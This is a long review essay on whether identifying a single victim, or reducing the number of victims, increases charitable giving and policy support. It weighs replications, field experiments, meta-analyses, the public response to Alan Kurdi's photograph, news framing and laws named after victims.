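Identifying a victim did reduce help when it revealed that the victim was a foreigner. Majumder and colleagues had added versions in which the children were American or Russian, with the same photographs and suitable names. People offered the Russian children less than the American ones, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also offered the Russian children less than they offered children they knew nothing about, and reported less distress and sympathy. This matters for international campaigns that feature identified victims,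 because a victim who wins sympathy in one country may win less in another.

The open-science group FORRT keeps a public atlas of replications. In August 2026 it listed only one attempt to replicate each of these two founding papers, Maier's for *Sympathy and callousness* and Majumder's for *The "identified victim" effect*, and recorded both as failures.

Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, also tested the effect of identifying a victim, using real money. Their study was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before anyone knew the results. In each of two experiments, more than 1,700 people chose between taking 60 pence while a poor child got 10, and taking 50 pence while the child got 50. Following Small and Loewenstein, the first experiment varied whether the researchers had already drawn the child from a group or would do so later.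 In the second, some participants saw a four-year-old's photograph and learned the child's name, age, sex and nationality, while others learned only that there was a child.

When people could see what each option meant for the child, 93% chose the generous option for a child who had already been selected, and 92% did so for a child yet to be selected. The shares were also similar for identified and unidentified children, at 91% and 93%. Vu and colleagues suspect that almost everyone was willing to give up 10 pence so that a child could have 40 pence more, which left no room for identifying the child to increase generosity.

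Some of their data bear on that suspicion. Other participants could see what they themselves would get but had to click a button, free of charge, to see what the child would get. More than half didn't click, and the share choosing the generous option fell to around 60%. That left plenty of room for identification to increase generosity, yet 64% chose generously for the identified child and 66% for the unidentified one. In the experiment on determined children, 65% chose generously for a child already drawn and slightly under 60% for one yet to be drawn, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .061) in an exploratory analysis. Vu and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the child's payoff might itself have weakened an effect of identification. So their experiments do not support the identifiable victim effect, but they do not rule out a modest one where giving costs more.

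*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five experiments that are in some ways the most revealing. Daniel Västfjäll had often worked with Slovic, so he was unlikely to be hostile to the theory. Across 7,996 participants, identifying the victim more fully could arouse more feeling, but it had no effect on how much people gave.

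Emotion was related to giving in these experiments. People who rated their emotions before deciding on a donation gave more than those who rated them afterwards. In Majumder's data, participants who felt more sympathy tended to offer more. But sympathetic people may simply be more generous, so this correlation doesn't show that a campaign can increase gifts by increasing sympathy.

Campaigns often need support for a policy more than donations. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, asked about policy support, volunteering and donations, and found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. They concede that their appeals may have differed from earlier ones in some way that mattered, and that people who think less analytically may respond more to a single victim.

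### Letters to real donors

Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, tested the effect on people who received appeals at home, which none of the experiments above had done. They sent fundraising letters about either one identifiable victim or a statistical victim to more than 25,000 people who had given to a charity before. The letter about the identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations.

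People in a field experiment on a charity's past donors don't know they are being studied, and they give their own money. But past donors have already made up their minds about the charity, and an identified victim may do more to win over strangers. The result is therefore better evidence of how a charity's mailing list will respond than of how people will respond to a new campaign.

In July 2026, René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam published a working paper, *The Science of Philanthropy Cleanup*, which sorts findings about giving by whether they replicate. According to Lake (2026, *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*), it places the identifiable victim effect among those that do not hold up, citing field experiments and a registered report. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

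Bekkers and colleagues found that about 60% of replications in the field reached the same conclusion as the original study. Asking people directly for money works, and so does matching their donations. *Unit asking* also held up. In this technique, the fundraiser first asks donors what they would give to help one person, then what they would give to help the whole group. Moche and colleagues also found that unit asking made people more sensitive to the number in need. A single victim may be more useful for helping donors make comparisons than for evoking pity.

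The working paper also suggests why earlier research might have been too optimistic. Fewer than 1% of publications on giving are replications. Of the papers the team could check automatically, 13% contained an error that changed whether a result was statistically significant, and 70% of those errors favoured the paper's own hypothesis. These figures do not show that any of the experiments described here contained an error.

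### What defenders of the effect can still argue

The most serious objection to the failed replications is that they used imaginary money. It is easy to be fair to millions of Ethiopians when the donation is hypothetical, and a face may only make a difference when donors have to give real money. Small and Loewenstein had suggested something like this in 2003, before the replications. They thought that people might be less emotionally engaged when no real money was at stake, because when they asked their 42 students how sympathetic and how responsible they felt for the Habitat families, the two versions of the letter again produced no significant difference.

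The objection cannot explain why Majumder and colleagues did not find the effect that Kogut and Ritov found, because Kogut and Ritov's students in Jerusalem were also imagining their donations. It is stronger against Maier's replication, since donors in the original Rokia study gave real money. Lesner and Rasmussen, and Vu and colleagues, used real money and found no effect, but neither study used Rokia's letter. The obvious experiment would give a few thousand people five one-dollar bills each and the original letters. FORRT's atlas lists no such attempt.

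Another criticism of the replication by Majumder and colleagues is that it capped donations at $5, whereas Kogut and Ritov let people name any sum. In one group, 36% of participants chose the maximum, and some of them might have offered more without the cap. But the original Habitat experiment also had a $5 cap and still found a difference, even though 39% of people gave the full amount when the charity had not yet chosen a family. Majumder's participants also offered less to Russian children despite the cap.

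The same result helps address the worry that online participants, who are paid little, may barely read the stories and so could not be affected by them. These participants noticed whether a child was American or Russian, and both their feelings and their offers changed accordingly. Israeli students in the early 2000s may nonetheless have responded to faces in a way that Americans in 2019 did not. Majumder and colleagues reasonably reply that an effect confined to one population would matter much less, and that a transnational campaign could hardly rely on it.

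Their data can't settle the objection about photographs. The researchers slightly distorted the children's faces to make them harder to recognise, and they used the same distorted faces for the American and Russian children. The difference between those groups therefore shows that participants noticed the names and nationalities, but not whether the pictures had any effect. Vu and colleagues showed a child with a neutral expression, though earlier research had found that sad faces raise more money. A defender could say that neither team properly tested the effect of a face.

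Moche's experiments are the best answer to the charge that the replications used weak material, because their appeals changed what people felt and still did not change donations. Someone defending the effect would have to argue that the change in feeling was too small to increase donations and that a more harrowing appeal would succeed. That is possible, but it is a much more modest claim than the one that made Rokia famous, that a photograph and a few sentences could double what people gave.

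## Experiments that vary the number of victims

In the replication by Majumder and colleagues, people offered about $3 whether one child was sick or eight. Other researchers have found that people offer more for a larger number of victims, though not nearly in proportion, and some have found that they offer less. Compassion fade refers only to this last pattern, the only one in which a campaign would lose support by stating the true number. If concern rises slowly with the number of victims, the campaign still gains a little by proving how large the danger is.

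The number of victims also means different things in different experiments. In some, it is the number the donation will save, so a larger number makes the donation more valuable. In others, it is the number in danger, most of whom the donation won't reach, so a donor can ignore that number without being callous.

### Birds and wars

The best-known flat result comes from the early 1990s, when the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to protect 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from preventable, human-caused deaths. According to *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, the amounts varied little. Someone who offers the same sum for 200,000 birds as for 2,000 values each bird at a hundredth as much.

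Economists who specialise in such surveys have replied that well-designed ones often do detect scope, meaning that people offer more for the larger programme. This is plausible, since hardly anyone has a price for a migrating bird in mind and an answer may simply express approval of protecting birds. But a survey detects scope whenever the larger programme reliably attracts more money, even if a hundred times as many birds attract only a fifth more. Concern could therefore usually rise with the number at stake, as the economists argue, but far too slowly, as the psychologists argue.

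Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Slovic and three colleagues asked people to judge the size of wars from their death tolls. The judgements followed a power function with an exponent of 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. When the researchers presented the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which made the judgements almost proportional. Participants did not have to pay anything, but the experiment suggests that some of the insensitivity comes from how the number is presented.

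### The same lives in a larger camp

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested the proportion effect using the 1994 Rwandan refugee crisis, when cholera spread through the camps in Zaire. They asked 54 students to imagine being an official in a small developing country who had to choose between aid programmes and programmes for roads or jobs at home. Two aid programmes would each provide enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. Students compared each of these with the domestic programmes but never with each other. On a scale from −6 to +6, they leaned slightly towards the aid programme when it served the small camp (0.45) and slightly against it when it served the large one (−0.20). At the end, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% preferred the larger camp and 42% saw no difference.

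The gap was much wider in a second experiment, in which 162 students considered sending a plane with water-purification equipment that would keep about 1,500 people alive. They rated the benefit at 6.5 out of 8 for camps of 11,000 people and 4.5 for camps of 250,000. They would send the plane 93% of the time to the small camps and 59% to the large ones. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

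*Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated both experiments with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. It reproduced the original result of the plane experiment twice. But in all three repeats of the experiment with the domestic programmes, the original result was reversed, and people preferred to save lives in the *larger* camp. None of these effects was trivial. Leaving other influences aside, camp size accounted for 62% and 24% of the variation in the two plane replications, and for between 6% and 21% in the other three.

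Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including the way people compare the options and a wish to put their own country first. The wording of the original experiments suggests another. In the plane experiment, every page gave percentages. The plane might let a small camp meet 50% of its need for water instead of 5%, but a large camp only 7% instead of 5%. The figure of 1,500 lives appeared in the introduction. In the other experiment, each programme would save 4,500 refugees. People may favour the larger share when they see percentages, and otherwise take a camp of 250,000 as a sign of a worse emergency. No experiment has confirmed this, but it would explain why the same researchers found large effects in opposite directions.

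Participants also changed their minds in the original team's third experiment. The 165 students first said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant, and about two-thirds demanded more lives when the disease killed more people. Taken literally, the median answers in this group imply that a life was worth about $1,100 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year, but $100 if it killed 290,000. The researchers then told all the students how many lives each treatment would save and asked them to rank the treatments. Most now preferred saving 20,000 people out of 290,000 to saving 10,000 out of 15,000, and only 16% ranked the treatments by the share of patients saved.

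People who already care about a cause may be less sensitive to proportions. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes an experiment in which 181 students read that a hurricane had destroyed the breeding platforms of some wood storks, and that local groups wanted to rebuild 450 platforms. Students who did not consider themselves environmentalists offered an average of $14.46 when the population was 1,100 storks and $9.49 when it was 25,000. Environmentalists offered $18.08 and $19.00, respectively. Only 57 of the students were environmentalists, and the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant for volunteering but not for money. If the difference is real, supporters' reactions to a campaign's statistics are a poor guide to how other people will react.

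Hearing about other victims can also make helping less rewarding, because bad feelings about the children a donor cannot help reduce the pleasure of helping those the donor can. Västfjäll, Slovic and Marcus Mayorga called this *pseudoinefficacy* in 2015. It may explain why people in *Sympathy and callousness* gave Rokia less when her story came with statistics about millions of others.

### One child, two children, eight

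In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) tested when help starts to fall as the number of victims grows, and concluded that it may fall as early as the second victim. They showed Swedish students photographs and stories of poor children. Some students saw Rokia, some saw a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, and some saw both and learned that their gift would go to both. The table gives average gifts in Swedish kronor. Students in the first three experiments could give up to 70 kronor, roughly $10.

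| Participants | Money | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 students | Imaginary | 37.7 | 26.3 | – |
| 168 students | Real | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |
| 107 students, each judging groups of every size | Real, for one randomly chosen decision | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| 131 students: unrelated children | Imaginary | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| 131 students: children described as a family | Imaginary | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |

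Gifts fell each time the number of unrelated children rose. Adding the second child reduced imaginary gifts by 30% but real ones by only 12%. Västfjäll and colleagues report the difference in real gifts as statistically significant, but it is significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that two children would attract more than one. On a two-sided test, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is about one in ten. Defenders of the identifiable victim effect blame failed replications on the use of imaginary money, but here imaginary money made the effect look much bigger.

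In the experiment with 107 students, the researchers also recorded electrical activity in the facial muscles used for smiling and frowning. Activity in the smiling muscle was strongest when students looked at one child and much weaker for two or eight. Activity in the frowning muscle showed no reliable trend. The students apparently felt no less sorry for eight children than for one, but they felt less pleasure, perhaps less of the warm glow of expecting to help.

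Västfjäll and colleagues then asked 559 American students to choose between two plans for dealing with a train leaking toxic gas. Under the first plan, either 40 or 60 people would die, with equal probability. Under the second, either 150 people would die or nobody would. About half of the students chose the second plan, even though it would kill more people on average. In another version, the better outcome of the second plan was one death instead of none, and students saw a photograph of the person who would die, a chemical engineer called John Davis. Support for the plan dropped to 34%. It was 33% when two named engineers would die and 40% when three would.

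The researchers attribute this to a strong aversion to losing a single identified victim, but Davis's death also removed the chance that nobody would die. Many students said this chance had attracted them to the risky plan. No version included one *unnamed* death, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The small rise from two engineers to three could also be random variation.

### Whether people hold their feelings back

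Cameron and Payne theorized that people hold back feelings that might prove expensive. They first checked whether people expect helping many victims to cost more than helping one. On a seven-point scale, students rated the cost of helping eight children from Darfur at 4.5 and the cost of helping one child at 3.3. Cameron and Payne then ran three experiments, all with students at the University of North Carolina.

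In one experiment, researchers told half of 120 students that they would later have to say how much they would donate. These students felt slightly less compassion for eight children than for one, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment did not clearly show compassion fading as the number of victims grew. The other students, who expected only to rate their feelings, felt more compassion for eight children than for one.

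In another experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to record how upset they felt about one, four or eight children. Only students good at controlling their emotions were less upset when there were more children, and the difference between them and the other students became clear after about half a minute. Their distress over eight children did not surge and then drop, so Cameron and Payne concluded that these students had stopped the feeling from developing.

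Finally, the researchers asked 112 students either to look at the children with detachment or to let themselves feel their emotions. Among students told to be detached, distress grew during the minute if they saw one child but not if they saw eight. Among students told to feel their emotions, it grew whether they saw one child or eight. This is the best evidence for the theory, because the researchers manipulated emotional control instead of only measuring it. However, among the students who saw eight children, the instruction made no significant difference.

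*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment on expected donations with 1,177 Americans, almost ten times as many as the original. Expecting to be asked about money did not change how people responded to the number of children. In both conditions, they felt more compassion for eight children than for one, although the number of children accounted for only 2% of the variation in compassion. They also felt worse after seeing eight. Hypothetical donations did not differ significantly.

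The replication had its own weakness, which was that telling people about the donation question made little difference to whether they expected a request for money. Of those who were told, 67% said they had expected one, compared with 59% of those who weren't. Pictures of suffering children probably look like a charity appeal whatever the instructions. Hagman and colleagues therefore compared people who had expected a request with people who had not. Those who expected one felt more compassion, the opposite of what Cameron and Payne's theory predicts. Skill at controlling emotions didn't alter the effect of the number of victims either.

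Slovic and Västfjäll both worked on this replication, and the result is awkward for their own theory too. It weakens a rival theory, but the replication did not find the pattern that both theories are meant to explain.

### The pooled evidence and its limits

*Helping one or helping many?* (2019), a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 95 separate samples and 13,259 people, supports compassion fade. Larger groups of victims received less help, both when people stated their intentions and when they acted. As the number of victims grew, people expected less pleasure from helping and thought their help would have less impact, but their empathic concern did not change significantly. This agrees with the smiling-muscle results from the Swedish students. If this is right, "compassion fade" is a rather misleading name, because people still feel for the victims but expect less from helping them.

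The pooled result calls for some caution because the samples averaged only about 140 people. An experiment that divides 140 people into two groups has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about half a standard deviation, which is twice the gap in real gifts between one and two Swedish children. Studies that small are also especially prone to publication bias, and correcting for it removed the average effect of identifying a victim. A correction might not remove the effect of the number of victims, but Majumder's and Hagman's teams later compared one child with eight in much larger samples, and neither found that people offered less for eight.

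Maier and colleagues suggested that the literature shows insensitivity to the number of victims rather than a preference for a single victim. Majumder's and Hagman's results on donations support this interpretation, as does the study by Hart, Lane and Chinn. *Framing Effects in Persuasive Messaging* (Garinther, 2021) reports experiments in which donations for a group of 15 or 20 refugees did not differ from donations for a single refugee.

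An average that shows no effect could hide opposite responses, though. Kogut, Slovic and Vastfjall (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, found a preference for single victims among western Israelis but not among Bedouin, whose culture is more collectivist. An experiment that mixed two such groups might find little overall effect and miss a real one in one of them. Even so, Maier's reading is safer for charitable gifts, because the evidence that help falls as the number of victims rises comes largely from small samples and hypothetical donations, while several much larger studies found no fall. Even if help doesn't fall, a famine affecting millions may attract no more of it than one hungry girl.

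Two studies of polar bears suggest that the number of victims may affect support for policies differently from how it affects donations. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* found that students who were not environmentalists offered less to help all the remaining bears than to help one bear with a name. But the same paper cites an earlier study by Hart, in which information about the harm to all polar bears produced more support for climate policies than information about a single bear. Ten dollars might help one bear, but only a policy could save the species, so thinking about all the bears may make a donation seem pointless and a policy seem necessary.

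### Making numbers count

People seem more willing to help a larger group when they see it beside a smaller one. Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021), in *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving*, ran three online experiments with 1,348 people, in which joint evaluation reversed the usual preference for one victim over several. This fits the theory that numbers are hard to judge alone. However, each of the 107 Swedish students saw appeals for one, two and eight children and still gave less as the number rose. They saw the appeals one after another, so they may never have compared them. A campaign can't assume that people will remember last week's appeal when they read this week's. Unit asking gets around this, because a donor who has just offered $5 for one child will find it uncomfortable to offer the same amount for twenty.

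Another option is to present victims as one group. In the last row of the table, eight children described as siblings attracted as much in donations as a single child, and 60% more than the same eight described as strangers. Smith, Faro and Burson (2013), in *More for the many*, had already found that children in need attract larger donations when they belong to one family, and that endangered animals do when they appear to move in unison. They attribute this to people seeing the victims as a single unit.

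The Swedish experiment leaves room for doubt about that explanation. It had only about 26 students in each group, and the siblings shared one photograph while the unrelated children had separate ones. Students also thought the eight siblings needed help more than the eight unrelated children did (3.8 out of 5, against 2.9), perhaps because they thought a poor family with eight children was in serious trouble. The method restored gifts only to the level for one child, so it stopped the decline but didn't lead people to give more when there were more children.

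Changing only the wording has had less effect. Earlier research found that readers see "people in a group" as having more of a mind than "a group of people", and feel more sympathy for them. Garinther largely replicated this with students reading about the staff of a small accounting firm. When the people were refugees who needed aid, the "people in a group" wording made them seem more capable of feeling, but it did not increase donations or motivation to help.

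Campaigners have also tried to make large numbers visible without singling anyone out. In 1994, activists placed 38,000 pairs of shoes around the US Capitol, one for each American who dies from gunshots in a year. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues mention the display as an attempt to overcome numbness, but did not test whether it changed what anyone felt or did.

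## Donations, news coverage and laws after a victim becomes known

On 2 September 2015, a small boat carrying refugees from Turkey towards Greece capsized and five people drowned. One was Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy. The next day, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of his body on a Turkish beach. By then the war in Syria had killed an estimated 250,000 people.

Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" rose sharply within days of the photograph, then fell over the following weeks almost to their August level. The Swedish Red Cross had been collecting money for Syrian refugees in Sweden since 4 August, so its records cover the weeks before and after the photograph. The donation figures exclude single gifts of more than a million kronor.

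| Period | Average donated per day (kronor) | Multiple of the week before |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | 1 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | about 55 |
| Second week after | 404,626 | about 12 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | 1.7 (not statistically significant) |

The number of donations rose more than a hundredfold, about twice as much as the total amount given, so the average gift shrank. The photograph seems to have attracted many people who gave modest sums. The number of people signing up to give every month also rose, from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and hardly any had cancelled by January.

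Heizler and Israeli (2024), in *Does a Tragic Event Affect Different Aspects of Attitudes toward Immigration?*, describe the link Slovic's team drew between the photograph and these donations as circumstantial. That is fair, because there was no similar fund unaffected by the photograph to compare with, but very little else could have multiplied donations by 55 in a few days. The records don't show whether donors were responding to the boy or to a crisis that was suddenly in every newspaper.

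This need not contradict the large replications in which a name and a face made no difference to donations. Participants in an experiment read whichever appeal the researchers give them, whereas most people outside the laboratory never read the appeal. The photograph may have worked mainly by getting their attention.

The decline is also hard to interpret. Someone who gave in September had no particular reason to give again in October, even if they felt just as strongly. According to Tent (2015), Sweden's cross-party consensus in favour of welcoming refugees also came under strain in October, amid arson attacks on asylum centres and racially motivated stabbings at a school near Gothenburg. People may have felt less for the boy, or they may have begun to see the welcoming of refugees as a political dispute.

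### Whether opinion and asylum policy moved

European Social Survey interviewers happened to be working in Portugal that summer and autumn. Heizler and Israeli compared 231 people interviewed between 10 June and the end of August with 251 interviewed between 3 September and 5 October. Opposition to admitting immigrants was 0.24 standard deviations lower in the later group, about the difference that seven extra years of education made. This group also objected less to having an immigrant as a boss or in-law.

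Their beliefs about what immigration does to jobs, crime and culture did not improve, and if anything they saw slightly more of a threat. Their views on which qualifications immigrants should have did not change significantly either. Heizler and Israeli conclude that compassion changed the attitudes closest to emotion and left the more reasoned ones alone. The result on perceived threat supports this conclusion, but the result on qualifications is weaker evidence because its margin of error is just wide enough to include a drop as large as the one in opposition.

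To check that opinion was not changing over time anyway, Heizler and Israeli repeated the analysis around an invented event on 20 June and found no effect. Attitudes to gay people, which the drowning had no reason to affect, did not change either. But Heizler and Israeli also assume that nothing else relevant happened in Europe during those weeks, when in fact Germany decided, within days of the drowning, to admit thousands of refugees stranded in Hungary. Only about 40 of the interviews took place in the first half of September, so most of the later group had heard about both the drowning and Germany's decision.

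An earlier paper from the same survey, *The identifiable victim effect and public opinion toward immigration* (Heizler and Israeli, 2021), offers what looks like an ideal test. In April 2015 about 1,200 people drowned in the Mediterranean within a week, when two boats capsized. The paper found that Kurdi's death shifted Portuguese opinion on immigration but the drownings did not. The shift faded after a little over a month, when opposition returned to its previous level.

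They attribute the contrast to the identifiable victim effect, but April and September differed in at least four ways. Kurdi was a toddler whose name was known. There was an extraordinary photograph of him. He died after a summer in which the arrival of refugees had become a dominant story in Europe. By September, charities had funds open and politicians had positions to defend. Any one of these differences might have been enough to change opinion, or it might have taken all of them together.

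Later events suggest that a photograph of a pitiable child is not enough by itself. Newspapers published other touching pictures of refugee children over the following year, to little effect. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* notes that the drowning of 700 refugees in May 2016 received far less coverage than Kurdi's death and drew no compassionate response from politicians. The paper presents this as compassion fade. But the drownings also came after Europe had spent months arguing about refugees, when another shock was less newsworthy than the first had been.

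The most useful evidence on timing comes from Sohlberg, Esaiasson and Martinsson (2018), in *The changing political impact of compassion-evoking pictures*. They surveyed a panel repeatedly in the weeks after the drowning, and each round included an experiment in which they showed people the photograph again. At first, seeing the picture increased support for liberal refugee policies on both the left and the right. By October, its effect depended on people's ideology. Forgetting can't explain the change, since people had just seen the picture. Sohlberg and colleagues think that people had by then had time to consider what the policies would involve. Because 95% of participants had already seen the photograph before the study, the experiment measures the effect of a reminder and may understate the effect of seeing it for the first time.

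The choice of picture may matter more for some audiences than for others. *Visual Portrayals of People in Need* reports experiments with 25 news images of the Syrian refugee crisis and more than 4,500 people in Sweden, the United States and Britain. Liberals were about equally sympathetic whichever image they saw. According to an LSE blog post on research into refugee images, conservatives felt more sympathy for the group when they saw vulnerable children than when they saw grown men. The post also reports that the identified victim effect failed to replicate in two of three countries. If these results hold, a picture like the one of Kurdi helps a campaign mainly by winning over people who would otherwise be unmoved. It does so because it shows an innocent child, whether or not viewers know the child's name.

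Policy went in opposite directions in different countries. Canada, where Kurdi's family had hoped to end up, was in the middle of an election campaign, in which Canadians could demand action. They could also act themselves through a scheme that let private sponsors take responsibility for supporting a refugee family. *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* links the photograph to the election debate and to a programme that resettled some 40,000 Syrians over the next two years. It also cites a survey in which 83% of private sponsors said the boy's death had influenced them. The survey covered only people who became sponsors, and people are not very good at knowing what caused their decisions, but the figure is high enough to take seriously. In Ontario, according to *The governmental health policy-development process for Syrian refugees*, the photograph sped up work on refugees' health care.

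Sweden's government introduced border controls in November 2015, before the Red Cross campaign had ended. The European Union's agreement with Turkey to reduce arrivals followed in March 2016. In *Regaining Control?*, Solodoch compared people surveyed just before and just after each measure, and found that the border controls reduced opposition to immigration in Sweden and the agreement reduced it in Germany. So opposition may fall because people feel reassured that fewer refugees will come, and not necessarily because they feel more compassion.

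Over a longer period, European support for refugees looks steady. Bansak, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2023), in *Europeans’ support for refugees of varying background is stable over time*, ran the same kind of experiment in 2015–16 and in 2022, with 33,000 people in all. Their results count against the idea that repeated crises exhaust people's solidarity. They also make it unlikely that a single photograph permanently changed European attitudes.

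### What larger sets of donations show

To learn whether donors generally prefer a single victim, researchers need many ordinary appeals rather than one famous case, and fundraising websites have thousands. In *Compassion for all*, Meier (2023) analysed 64,024 projects from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia on GoFundMe, a website where anyone can ask the public for money. He used image-recognition software to count the people in each project's main picture, then compared projects in the same category with similar descriptions, so that a sick child's appeal wasn't compared with a college football team's.

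Projects that pictured more people tended to raise slightly more money. Among projects picturing up to twelve people, most estimates were around $25 for each additional person. That is under 1% of the $4,390 the average project raised, and the result varied between countries and statistical methods. Still, none of Meier's 256 main models showed a significant fall in donations as the number of people rose, although a fall would be expected if compassion fade were strong in everyday giving.

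Meier attributes this result to the site's layout, where visitors see many projects in a grid, because people give more weight to numbers when they can compare them. He therefore advises someone raising money for a sick child to show the whole family. But he counted everyone in the picture, including people who didn't need help. A photograph of a girl with her parents, for example, counts as three people even if only she is sick. A big family may also have more friends who donate after following a link straight to its page, without ever seeing the grid. Meier tried to adjust for this by including each project's shares and comments on social media, but these are a crude measure of how many friends a family has. His study gives good reason to doubt that fundraisers should always show one person alone, but it is much weaker evidence that donors care about how many people they help.

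*Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism* (Hornsey, Spence and Chapman, 2026) compared how well empathy and a belief that the money will do a lot of good predict giving. It pooled 416 results from 124 papers, with 74,797 participants. Belief in effectiveness looked slightly more important, with an average correlation with giving of 0.34, against 0.25 for empathy.

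That ranking depends on how the researchers studied effectiveness. When they asked people how effective a charity was, the correlation between the answers and giving was 0.42. When they varied what people read about a charity's effectiveness, the correlation was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who already like a charity probably rate it as effective and give to it, so a strong correlation can arise even if neither causes the other. Hornsey and colleagues conclude that people may see themselves as effective altruists but give based on empathy.

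A few sentences about cost-effectiveness may also be too weak to change what anyone believes. The same suspicion should apply to links between empathy and giving where researchers only measured empathy, since Moche's appeals increased feeling without increasing donations.

Reviews of fundraising research are more encouraging. *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 systematic reviews and put "emphasising individual beneficiaries" among the four best-supported ways to raise more. But its last search for reviews was in March 2021, before the large replications, and its summary of the evidence for showing one victim instead of a group lists only one review, *Helping one or helping many?*, whose samples were mostly small. The average effect across all fundraising techniques was a correlation of only 0.08. Even that may be too high, since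 Lake reports that replications of research on giving consistently find weaker effects than the originals, and reviews of published studies include those exaggerated results.

### Emotion and blame in the news

Most people learn about distant deaths from journalists and each other, so numbness could begin with what they read. In *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues (2021) used software to measure the emotion in online news articles and social media posts that mentioned deaths, and found that the language became less emotional as the number of deaths rose. This is the closest thing to evidence of psychic numbing in ordinary public discussion, and the writers did not know they were being studied.

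Writers may use drier prose for large death tolls because of the subject, even if they care a great deal. A report on one death is usually about a person, with a grieving mother to quote. A report on 50,000 deaths often covers a war or an epidemic over many months, and it will contain estimates, agencies and dates. Software scores for individual articles are also a poor measure of total attention. A disaster that kills thousands can generate many more articles than a car crash, so readers may find each article slightly less moving but read many more of them.

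When journalists tell one person's story instead of reporting numbers, they may lead viewers to blame the people affected by a problem. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished *episodic* news, about a particular person or event, from *thematic* news, about trends, causes and policies. He showed people television reports of one kind or the other and asked them who was responsible for the problem. Viewers were more inclined to blame poor people for their poverty after an episodic report, and to blame society or the government after a thematic one.

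If Iyengar is right, a news report about one victim can arouse sympathy and still reduce support for political action. A viewer may pity an unemployed mother and send her $20, but conclude that she should have stayed in school. His own experiments did not always show this effect. When the reports were about unemployment, viewers tended to blame the economy and the government whichever kind of report they saw. The risk is probably greatest when the audience already half believes that the victims brought it on themselves, and smallest with a victim like Kurdi, whom nobody could blame.

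Later researchers tested persuasion more directly. Gross (2008), in *Framing Persuasive Appeals*, gave people newspaper columns arguing against mandatory minimum prison sentences. A column about one prisoner aroused more sympathy, but a column with general arguments was more persuasive overall. Aarøe (2011), in *Investigating Frame Strength*, studied a Danish rule that restricts immigration through marriage. An individual's story was more persuasive than general arguments among people who reacted to it with strong emotion, but less persuasive among those who felt little. People who react strongly may have been sympathetic to begin with, so her result does not prove that a more harrowing story would persuade the others. Her result fits Hart's finding that information about all polar bears won more support for climate policies than information about one.

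Identification can also increase anger. In *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein (2005) adapted their 2003 game about sharing money with a loser so that players could pay to punish someone who had behaved selfishly. Players punished more severely when the selfish player had already been determined, even though they learned nothing about who it was, and their anger appeared to explain the difference. This was a single experiment, similar in design to the 2003 game, and it needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

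Keck and Sikkink's thesis requires somebody responsible as well as somebody harmed, so an identified culprit may help a campaign as much as an identified victim. But people's anger at a culprit is satisfied when that person goes to prison or loses a job, and the rule that allowed the harm can stay in place. Iyengar worried that people would blame the victim. They may also blame one wrongdoer and ask nothing of the government.

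### Laws that carry a victim's name

In July 1994 a man with previous convictions for sexual offences murdered his neighbour, seven-year-old Megan Kanka, in New Jersey. Her parents said they would have protected her if they had known about his convictions. They campaigned for a law requiring the authorities to tell residents about such offenders, and the state passed Megan's Law about three months after her death. Congress extended the requirement to every state in 1996. This case seems to include all the steps, from one child's death through public feeling and political pressure to a new law.

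Yet legislators already had a model to copy when the Kankas began campaigning. Washington State had passed a community notification law in 1990, and Congress was considering a national system of sex offender registers, named after Jacob Wetterling, a boy abducted in 1989. Hardly any voter would oppose such laws. Megan Kanka's death almost certainly affected their timing, but its effect on the eventual outcome is harder to judge, because similar laws might have spread more slowly without it.

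A known victim is much less certain to bring about a new law when there is organised opposition. In October 1998 two men murdered Matthew Shepard, a gay student in Wyoming, and his name and face became famous across the United States. Congress did not extend the federal hate crime law to cover sexual orientation until October 2009. Public sympathy for Shepard was no stronger by then than it had been a year after his death, but control of Congress and the presidency had changed.

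A list of laws named after victims leaves out the victims whose families campaigned and failed, and those whose families never found a sponsor. Kulig and Cullen (2017), in *Where Is Latisha's Law?*, examined American laws that commemorate crime victims and found that white victims were heavily overrepresented and Black victims rare. A name and a face, then, are not enough to get a law named after a victim. Legislators and journalists also have to regard the victim as a member of their own group, much as Majumder's American participants offered less to children with Russian names.

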